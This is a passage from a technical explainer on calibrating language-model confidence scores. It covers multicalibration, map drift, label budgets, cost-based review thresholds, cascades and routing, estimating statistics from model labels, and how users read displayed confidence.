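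A much larger comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, though none on language models. Smooth maps beat binning, and logistic maps did best on yes-or-no outcomes. *CalArena* ranked the maps by how much they improved the Brier score rather than ECE, because ECE favours maps that use bins and doesn't penalise a map for giving every item the same average score.

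The choice of method matters less with more data. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing logistic scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sometimes it is best not to correct the scores at all. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three models on seven datasets, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of the 21 cases, and in the other two it was already below 0.015. Shen says that logistic scaling improved calibration in every case, but the printed results show one exception, Qwen2.5-14B on the science test, where ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033.

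Logistic scaling is the safest default with up to about 100 labels. Tied scores aren't a problem, because identical raw scores get identical corrected ones. If a model uses only a handful of values and each has 50 or more labels, one bin per value is simple and easy to check. Rare values can be merged into their neighbours. Isotonic regression is suitable when there are several hundred labels and the reliability diagram has a shape that the logistic curve can't fit.

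### One map for everything, or one for each group

Applying a single correction to all scores can make calibration worse when groups of questions need opposite corrections. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options, where its mean score was 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%. It was underconfident on questions with three to five options, where its mean score was 63.3% and its accuracy was 68.7%. These errors partly cancelled, so the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the questions was only 0.073. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions, ECE rose to 0.173. Fitting a separate temperature to each group lowered it to 0.039.

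Language-model scores have the same problem. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) describes a model with a calibration error of 0.02 over five subjects combined and a higher error in each subject alone.

Fitting a separate map for each group soon leaves too little data for each map. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) grouped questions and answers by similarity and fitted a separate binning map for each group. They suggest a minimum of about 50 labelled answers per bin. They warn that this method overfits when groups are small, and they fit a smooth scaling map before binning to counter this.

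Even a well-chosen group can contain smaller groups with opposite errors. Among Laya's questions with three to five options, the mean score was 22 points too low for Japanese texts and 15 points too high for Arabic ones. Correcting for language as well as the number of options might therefore help, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups that need labels. Ten topics, five languages and four kinds of source make 200 combinations, which would require 10,000 labels at 50 each.

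### Multicalibration

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed *multicalibration* as a way around this problem. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. A Spanish answer about health counts towards both "Spanish" and "health", so its label helps correct the scores for both groups.

In practice the requirement is approximate. For group g, let w(v) be the share of its items with score v, and let accuracy(v, g) be the share of those that are right. The group's squared calibration error is

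error(g) = Σ_v w(v) × (accuracy(v, g) − v)²

The scores meet the requirement if, for every group on the list,

(share of all items in g) × error(g) ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. Smaller groups are allowed a larger error, because there is less data with which to measure it.

The basic algorithm is a loop:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 5%.
2. For every group and score level, multiply the squared gap between score and accuracy by the share of all items affected.
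3. Take the group and level with the largest result, and shift those items' scores to their observed accuracy.
4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 400 answers, and 320 are right. The table shows how many of each 100 are right.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 95 | 75 |
| Politics | 80 | 70 |

The list has two groups, "health" and "Spanish". Spanish answers are right 72.5% of the time, which gives 0.5 × 0.075² = 0.0028. Health answers are right 85% of the time, which gives 0.00125. The loop therefore starts by lowering all the Spanish scores to 72.5%. The health answers still at 80% are now all English, and 95% of them are right, so the next shift raises them to 95%. The largest remaining error is for Spanish health answers, which score 72.5% and are right 75% of the time. It contributes only 0.00016, and with a tolerance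 of 0.001 the loop stops. (This example skips the rounding.)

Before rounding, each shift lowers the Brier score on the labelled data by exactly the amount calculated in step 2. Here the two shifts lower it from 0.160 to 0.152. Since the Brier score can't fall below zero, the loop must eventually stop. It can still overfit, because late rounds may shift scores based on only a few items.

### Results with language models

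In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to four models and six sets of questions. Their main raw score was a version of P(True), not a number the model wrote. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

The basic loop overfit. On MMLU, its average Brier score was 0.252, better than the raw scores (0.305) but worse than a single logistic map (0.228). The researchers therefore made three changes. Each round corrected all the scores above or below some level, which involved more items, and used a logistic map instead of a constant shift. The loop stopped when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer fell, or when the next correction would affect too few items. This version scored 0.225.

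Averaged over 16 MMLU topics, the improved loop was also only slightly better than a single logistic map. The squared calibration error was 0.091 for the raw scores, 0.027 with the logistic map and 0.023 with the improved loop. No correction can add information that the raw score and the groups lack. On MathQA, the improved loop and the single logistic map both scored 0.1727, about what a constant score would get.

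In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups that do contain new information. They had Qwen3-8B reason about questions from four tests and used its P(True) for each answer as the raw score. They formed topic groups by clustering the questions. To form the reasoning groups, they had a larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each chain of reasoning and answer ten questions about it, such as whether Qwen3-8B had seriously considered two answers or revised an earlier claim.

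The new groups revealed errors that correction by topic had missed. After that correction, computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80% were well calibrated on average, with a mean score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50% of the answers were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

The next table gives Brier scores on answers not used for fitting. The second row is the constant-score baseline, calculated from the model's accuracy.

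| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same score for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| One binning map | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a single binning map hardly beat a constant, so the raw score contained little information there. Most of the later improvement came from the topics and the reasoning. The result is closer to a new predictor with extra inputs than to a correction of the model's own score.

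Those inputs require another model to read the reasoning behind every new answer. With the small Qwen3-4B as the reader, the combined Brier score on MMLU was 0.124 (lower is better). Simple text features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of hedging, gave 0.118 without any reader. The baselines did not include a raw score from a judge that had seen the reasoning, which would be a natural comparison.

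Topic groups are still important for reducing calibration error in the worst-calibrated topic. On PopQA, the largest squared calibration error in any topic was 0.436 with one binning map, 0.192 with reasoning groups alone and 0.090 with topic groups. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups left this error about the same, at 0.096.

### When a map stops holding

A map describes how one model's scores relate to its accuracy for one prompt and one mix of questions. Changing the model, the prompt or the mix of questions can make the map inaccurate.

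Changing the prompt can shift scores even when the answers stay the same. A correction fitted to answers presented as the user's could be badly wrong for answers presented as the model's own, which tend to get higher scores. Milder changes may have less effect. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models, their median confidence stayed between 90% and 95%.

Maps can also fail when moved between models. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to the token confidence of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on the same test. Llama's ECE rose by 0.458. Applying Llama's map to Qwen made almost no difference. A new version of a model should therefore be treated as a different model until someone has tested the map on it.

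Changes in difficulty are just as risky. Llama got 82% of GSM8K right but only 35% of a harder version. A map fitted on the easier test lowered ECE on the harder one by 0.209, but a map fitted on the harder test raised ECE on the easier one by 0.189. Fedorova and colleagues found a similar failure between MMLU, where Qwen3-8B got 83% right, and PopQA, where it got 21%. Correcting PopQA scores with topic groups fitted on MMLU worsened the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.468. Reasoning groups transferred better, with a Brier score of 0.245, probably because hesitation means about the same in both tests.

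A change in the mix of topics can make a map inaccurate even if the model behaves as before. In the 400-answer example, a score of 80% is right on average, but it becomes ten points too high if users start asking only about politics in Spanish. Multicalibrated scores are less affected when the mix of listed groups changes. Here the multicalibrated score would be 72.5%, which is only 2.5 points too high. Multicalibration does not give this protection when users ask about a new topic.

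Testing a map on randomly chosen items can overstate how well it will work on new material. With randomly divided items, separate temperatures reduced Laya's average error from 0.143 to 0.073. When Khan and Misri instead held out one whole dataset at a time, the error was 0.099, and calibration got worse on two of the seven datasets. Holding out a whole topic or time period gives a better estimate.

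### Re-testing and the number of labels

A workable routine needs two labelled samples. A fixed set shows the effect of a new model or prompt because the questions stay the same. A fresh random sample of current items also reflects changes in what people ask.

1. Store the map with the exact model version, prompt and settings that produced its scores.
2. Before changing the model or prompt, run the fixed set again and apply the old map.
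3. At regular intervals, such as every month, label a fresh sample and do the same.
4. In each group, compare the mean corrected score with the share that is right. Also check the scores near any threshold in use.
5. If a gap is larger than the sampling error, fit a new map and test it on labels that played no part in the fit.

The sampling error of a proportion gives the number of labels. To estimate a share p to within m either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

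n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| Margin | Labels per group at 80% accuracy | At 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 97 |
| 5 points | 246 | 385 |
| 3 points | 683 | 1,068 |

Checking a group's average takes about 100 labels to catch a gross failure and 250 to 400 to catch an error of five points. Checking each score level takes that many labels per level. With 20 groups, about one will exceed its 95% margin by chance, so a single group exceeding its margin is a reason to label more items there before replacing the map.

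Fitting a correction can take fewer labels than testing. Ma and colleagues saw substantial improvement with 50 labels. Easy questions needed more labels than hard ones because they produce few mistakes. A model that is 96% accurate makes only about two mistakes in 50 answers. Ma and colleagues suggest including extra wrong answers in the fitting set. This makes the model look less accurate than it is, so the fit must give the right answers more weight, or the corrected scores will be too low.

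Rare groups also need deliberate sampling, because a random sample of 1,000 items contains only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the total. Labelling extra items from that group solves the problem, as long as they count for less in any map or average that covers all the content.

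## Using scores to accept, refer, count and inform

Whether a score is good enough depends on whether someone uses it to accept answers, estimate a statistic or inform readers.

### The cost threshold

Suppose an answer has probability q of being right, a wrong answer causes a loss L, and a review costs c. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a reviewed answer still has a probability r of being wrong. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it has an expected cost of c + rL. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the two and shows that review is cheaper when

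q < 1 − r − c/L

If reviewers never make mistakes, an answer is worth reviewing whenever the chance that it is faulty is above c/L, the cost of review divided by the loss from a faulty answer. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty. Review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss, but not if it costs 40%.

A company might use a model to read the amounts on invoices. Suppose a wrong amount costs $50, a check costs $4, and checkers leave 2% of amounts wrong. The threshold above which accepting an amount costs less than reviewing it is then 1 − 0.02 − $4/$50 = 0.90. An amount with a 95% chance of being right costs $2.50 on average to accept and $5 to review, while one with an 80% chance costs $10 to accept and $5 to review. If a wrong amount cost $400, the threshold would be 0.97. If it cost only $4, the threshold would be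 below zero and no amount would be worth checking.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model gave 95% confidence to 60 answers and got 48 of them right. With a threshold of 0.90, the company would accept all 60 and lose $600 on the 12 errors. Reviewing the other 40 would cost $200, including losses from errors that reviewers leave uncorrected, which brings the total to $800. After recalibration, every score would be 80% or lower, so the company would review all 100 answers for $500.

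The probability also has to refer to the thing the company accepts. If an invoice has ten amounts, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 82%. The whole invoice therefore falls below the threshold of 0.90, even though each amount passes it.

It is safer to ask for the probability without mentioning costs and apply the costs afterwards. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested this with four language-model systems that review code. For all four, the probabilities led to higher losses when the prompt set the cost of an error at 10 than when it set equal costs. One likely reason is that the model had already adjusted its probability for the cost, so applying the threshold counted the cost twice. Even the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt were of little use. One system approved nothing and had a loss of 1.000, while the other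 three approved about 2% of the code and had losses of 1.010 to 1.130.

Reviewers who have time for only a fixed number of answers should start with those where a review saves the most. A 40% chance of a $5 error is an expected loss of $2, and a 10% chance of a $100 error is an expected loss of $10, so the second answer should be reviewed first even though it is less likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer could fix the error. In its test with time to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone nearly tied with ranking by both factors on one measure and did worse on another. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

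### The same threshold with different models

A threshold chosen for one model can work badly with another. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated how many labels had at least 90% confidence and how many of those were right. The table gives medians over 15 tasks. The scores are stated confidence for every model except Jev, the decision model.

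| Model | Labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Jev | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2% | 63.7% |

A research team that switched from Fable 5.1 to Luna and kept the same threshold would accept over four times as many labels, and the share of accepted labels that were wrong would rise from about 5% to 36%. Calibration also differs between tasks, so the team would need to check the threshold on each task.

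Low scores can still help people find mislabelled texts. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) ranked three models' labels from least to most confident. They plotted the share of errors found against the share of labels checked and measured the area under the curve, which is about 50 for a random order. Even a perfect ranking of GPT-4o's labels for stance (a text's position on an issue) would reach only 89, because 23% of them were wrong.

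GPT-4o's stated percentages reached 66 on stance, 65 on ideology and 59 on how news stories framed gun violence. The two smaller models' percentages ranged from 46 to 55, hardly better than a random order. A score that combined token probabilities from several models did best on average, at 67. In one case, checking the 20% of labels with the lowest combined scores found about half the errors.

### Passing unsure items to a stronger model

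A *cascade* sends every item to a cheap model first and passes the items with low scores to a more expensive one. Ibrahim and Zaki used Jev as the cheap model, at $0.027 per 1,000 items, and tried three chat models as the more expensive one.

| Partner | Partner's price per 1,000 items | Accuracy, partner alone | Accuracy, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.856 | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.443 | 62.2% | 63.9% |
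| Gemma 4 31B | $0.055 | 62.6% | 63.8% |

The accuracies are medians over the 15 tasks. The cascade with Gemini cost 56% as much as Gemini alone, and the one with Haiku cost 27% as much as Haiku alone. A cascade with Gemma can save less, because Gemma costs only about twice as much as Jev. Since every item goes through Jev first, this cascade is cheaper than Gemma alone only if fewer than about half the items are referred to Gemma.

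A cascade can beat the partner working alone because the two models make different mistakes. On the Indian English task, Jev was right and the best chat model wrong on 106 of 266 texts, while the chat model was right and Jev wrong on 40. The reported accuracies may be slightly too high, because the thresholds (0.8 for Gemini and 0.5 for Gemma) may have been chosen after the results were seen, which tends to favour thresholds that did well by chance.

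A cascade can't correct errors that the cheap model makes with high confidence. On the empathy task, Jev was confident about most texts and usually wrong, so a threshold of 0.9 would send only 22% of the texts to the next model.

### Routing across tasks and languages

A low score suggests that the small model is wrong, but passing the item to a large model helps only if the large model gets it right. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues measured this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026). They paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the same families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2). The models answered multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The score was token confidence, calculated as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options, so the results may not hold for stated confidence.

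The researchers counted an item as worth passing on if the small model was wrong and the large one was right. They calculated the AUROC, which is how often such an item had a lower score than an item not worth passing on. It averaged 0.705 for classifying texts by topic, 0.612 for reading comprehension, and 0.510, close to chance, for questions that test knowledge and reasoning.

When the small models passed the half of the items they were least confident about to the large models, accuracy was 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points higher on topics and 1.4 to 4.7 points higher on reading than when they passed on a random half. On the knowledge and reasoning questions, only Llama had a clear gain, of 1.1 points. Even on the fifth of these questions where they were most confident, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The large models didn't help much either, as their overall accuracy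 was only 24% to 29%. But a perfect choice of which half to pass on would have given an accuracy of 33% to 36%, compared with 20% to 25% when choosing by confidence.

Hossen and colleagues also compared how often each language's items were passed to the large model. They ranked the items in all four languages together, so a language with higher scores had fewer items passed on. The share passed on differed by 3 to 30 percentage points between the languages with the most and the fewest. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of model family and task, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

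| Language | Items passed on | Accuracy, one ranking | Accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Passing the same share of questions in every language to the large model removed the gap in access and barely reduced overall accuracy. But equal shares aren't necessarily fairer, because English speakers already had the most accurate answers and their lead grew slightly. A service has to decide whether to equalise access to the large model or the accuracy of the answers.

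Dropping low-scoring items instead of passing them on can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that accepting only confident predictions raised average accuracy but helped most in groups where accuracy was already high. The gaps were much smaller for models trained to have similar accuracy in every group before anything was dropped. Anyone using a threshold should therefore calculate coverage and accuracy for each group.

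### Counting with imperfect labels

Researchers often want a statistic, such as the share of hostile posts in two online forums, and have no interest in any single label. If p is the true share, s is the share of hostile posts that the model labels hostile, and f is the share of other posts that it wrongly labels hostile, the model will report a share of

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 20% of posts are hostile in both forums and the model finds 90% of them in each. It wrongly labels 5% of the other posts as hostile in one forum and 15% in the other, perhaps because people there use more slang. The model then labels 22% of all posts as hostile in the first forum and 30% in the second, a difference of eight percentage points, although the true shares are equal. Labelling more posts with the model makes the estimate of this false difference more precise but doesn't remove it.

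Keeping only the confident labels doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. If the model is less sure about sarcastic posts, the remaining posts will include a smaller share of sarcastic ones than the forum does. It is better to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the estimate.

### Choosing which items people label

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. Their method has four steps:

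1. The model labels every text, then states its confidence in each label in a second request.
2. People label some texts, and a small statistical model learns to predict the language model's error from its confidence.
3. Each remaining text gets a probability of human labelling in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error. The researchers update the predictions after every 50 or 100 labels or so.
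4. A formula combines the human and model labels into one estimate.

Because of the square root, sampling rates differ less than error rates. If high-confidence labels are wrong 1% of the time and low-confidence labels 25% of the time, people label five times as large a share of the low-confidence texts, not 25 times as large.

Let Ĥᵢ be the model's label for text i, Hᵢ the human label and πᵢ the probability that a person labels the text. Let ξᵢ be 1 if a person does label it and 0 otherwise. For an average, the estimate is

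(1/n) Σᵢ [λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model's labels get. Since ξᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1. The expected value of each term is therefore λĤᵢ + Hᵢ − λĤᵢ = Hᵢ, the human label. The model's label cancels out however wrong it is. Confidence affects only the sampling probabilities, which the researchers know because they set them. So the estimate stays valid even if the confidence scores don't track accuracy, as long as every text has some chance of human labelling.

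Suppose λ = 1 and a model labels 400 of 1,000 texts polite. Its confidence is high for 900 of the texts, and people label 90 of these, so each stands for ten. People also label 50 of the other 100, so each stands for two. In the high-confidence group, people change one label from impolite to polite, which adds 10 to the polite count. In the other group, they change ten labels to polite and two to impolite, a net gain of eight that adds 16. The estimated share of polite texts rises from 40.0% to 42.6%.

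Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five statistics, using about 500 human labels for each. They calculated the true value of each statistic from human labels for every text, and aimed for intervals that contain it 90% of the time. The gains in the table are in effective sample size, so a gain of 30% means that 500 human labels were as informative as 650 would be without the model.

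| Statistic | Intervals containing the true value, model labels only | Gain, sampling by confidence | Gain, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | 52% | 30% | −17% |
| Link between words like "we" and politeness | 69% | 319% | −8% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | 0% | 103% | 14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 2% | 30% | 21% |
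| Share of right-leaning articles | 90% | 64% | 61% |

Using only GPT-4o's labels gave misleading results for four of the five statistics. For global warming, the estimated link had the wrong direction, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on that task than on the others. With confidence-based sampling, the intervals contained the true value at least 91% of the time.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the confidence scores, because the method chooses λ to minimize the error, while the random-sampling version always used λ = 1. With λ = 1, poor model labels can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone, which explains the negative gains. Random sampling with a well-chosen λ would be a fairer comparison.

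Poor confidence scores can also reduce precision. If the model gives a wrong label high confidence and people check only 2% of such labels, each error they find counts 50 times, so the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample. Choosing λ well keeps the model's labels from adding to this variation but doesn't make up for a bad sampling plan. According to the paper's abstract, the results are at least as accurate as those from human labels alone, but according to its discussion, bad sampling can make this untrue. A minimum sampling probability for every text would limit the loss of precision.

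The method also assumes that the texts represent whatever the researchers want to study, that people can label any text it selects, and that the human labels are right. It can't correct a bias that the human labels share with the model's labels.

### Keeping the whole set of probabilities

A model can give a probability for every possible label instead of one label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to do this for news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They then estimated how the labels varied with, for example, a news outlet's political leaning, once using all the probabilities and once using only the most likely label from the same reply.

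Keeping all the probabilities reduced the typical error of the estimates in only five of nine comparisons without human labels, but in all nine when a sample of human labels was used to correct the estimates. In those nine, the reduction was 3% to 21% with the same kind of correction as above and λ = 1, and 0.6% to 4% with a more elaborate correction that also used the human labels to learn how to predict the rest.

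The improvement comes mainly from borderline texts. Suppose a sentence has a 55% chance of being opinion. If the model labels it "opinion", the expected squared error is 0.45, because the label is wrong 45% of the time. If the model gives a score of 0.55 instead, the expected squared error is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. At a 95% chance, the two errors are 0.050 and 0.048, so using scores helps little on clear cases.

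Using the whole probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by 6% to 12% for the news sentences and by 7% to 11% for the protests. For hateful comments, the reduction was about 6% with Sonnet 5, 1.5% with Qwen3 and almost zero with Luna. These savings are small, but they require only a longer reply from the model.

Some other results in the study suggest caution about correcting estimates with few human labels. When the simple correction used only the model's most likely label, it did worse than human labels alone in all six comparisons on comments and protests. Uncorrected probabilities had a lower error than the more elaborate correction in five of these six. Correction removes bias but adds sampling noise, and here the bias was often the smaller problem. However, a researcher can't know this without human labels, and labeling more texts reduces the noise but not the bias.

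### What readers think the model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 participants to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right, on 40 questions each. Participants saw each answer with an explanation but did not see the model's confidence. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's token-based confidence.

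| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The explanations conveyed little of the information in the model's probabilities about which answers were right. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers had no way to know that accuracy would be this low.

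Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording had a more useful effect, making people less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's judgements were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

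However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one, for example by looking it up.

### Showing a confidence score

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how people interpret a confidence score displayed under a chatbot's answer. They first interviewed eight people, who all wanted such scores but disagreed about what the scores meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people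 switched between meanings during the interview.

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. But asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a right or wrong answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

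On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. This effect is small for confidence levels as far apart as 85% and 30%. Percentages led to slightly lower trust than labels such as "high confidence". Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a clear difference to their trust.

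Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may therefore be preferable. This goes further than the evidence, because high confidence had raised trust at the start, and part of the larger fall may only have reversed that rise. Deliberately low scores would also lead people to check answers that don't need checking.

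The experiment can't show whether accurate scores help people, because the scores were unrelated to the truth and nobody saw enough answers to learn whether to rely on them. The interviews do give a good reason to explain the number on the screen. A developer who has run tests on similar questions could write "In our tests, about 85 of every 100 answers with this score were right", which rules out the other meanings.

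### Reporting a difference between groups

A researcher who reports that a model's scores differ between topics, languages or groups of people should also report:

- **The prompt**, with the model version and the scale. A change of wording may affect one group's scores more than another's.
- **The number of labelled items in each group**, how the researcher chose them, who labelled them, and how many had no usable score.
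- **The accuracy in each group**, or the share of true claims, next to the mean score. For news outlets, this means the ratings used for comparison.
- **Intervals** for each group and for the difference between groups, with the number of comparisons made.

For example, a report might use 400 labelled answers in each language and give a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80% in English, and 85% and 65% in Hindi. Overconfidence is then 8 points in English and 20 in Hindi. The difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18 if the two sets of questions are separate.

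If a test asks the same questions in several languages, the researcher should keep each question's translations together when calculating the interval. Hossen and colleagues did this with a bootstrap that always drew all four language versions of a question together.
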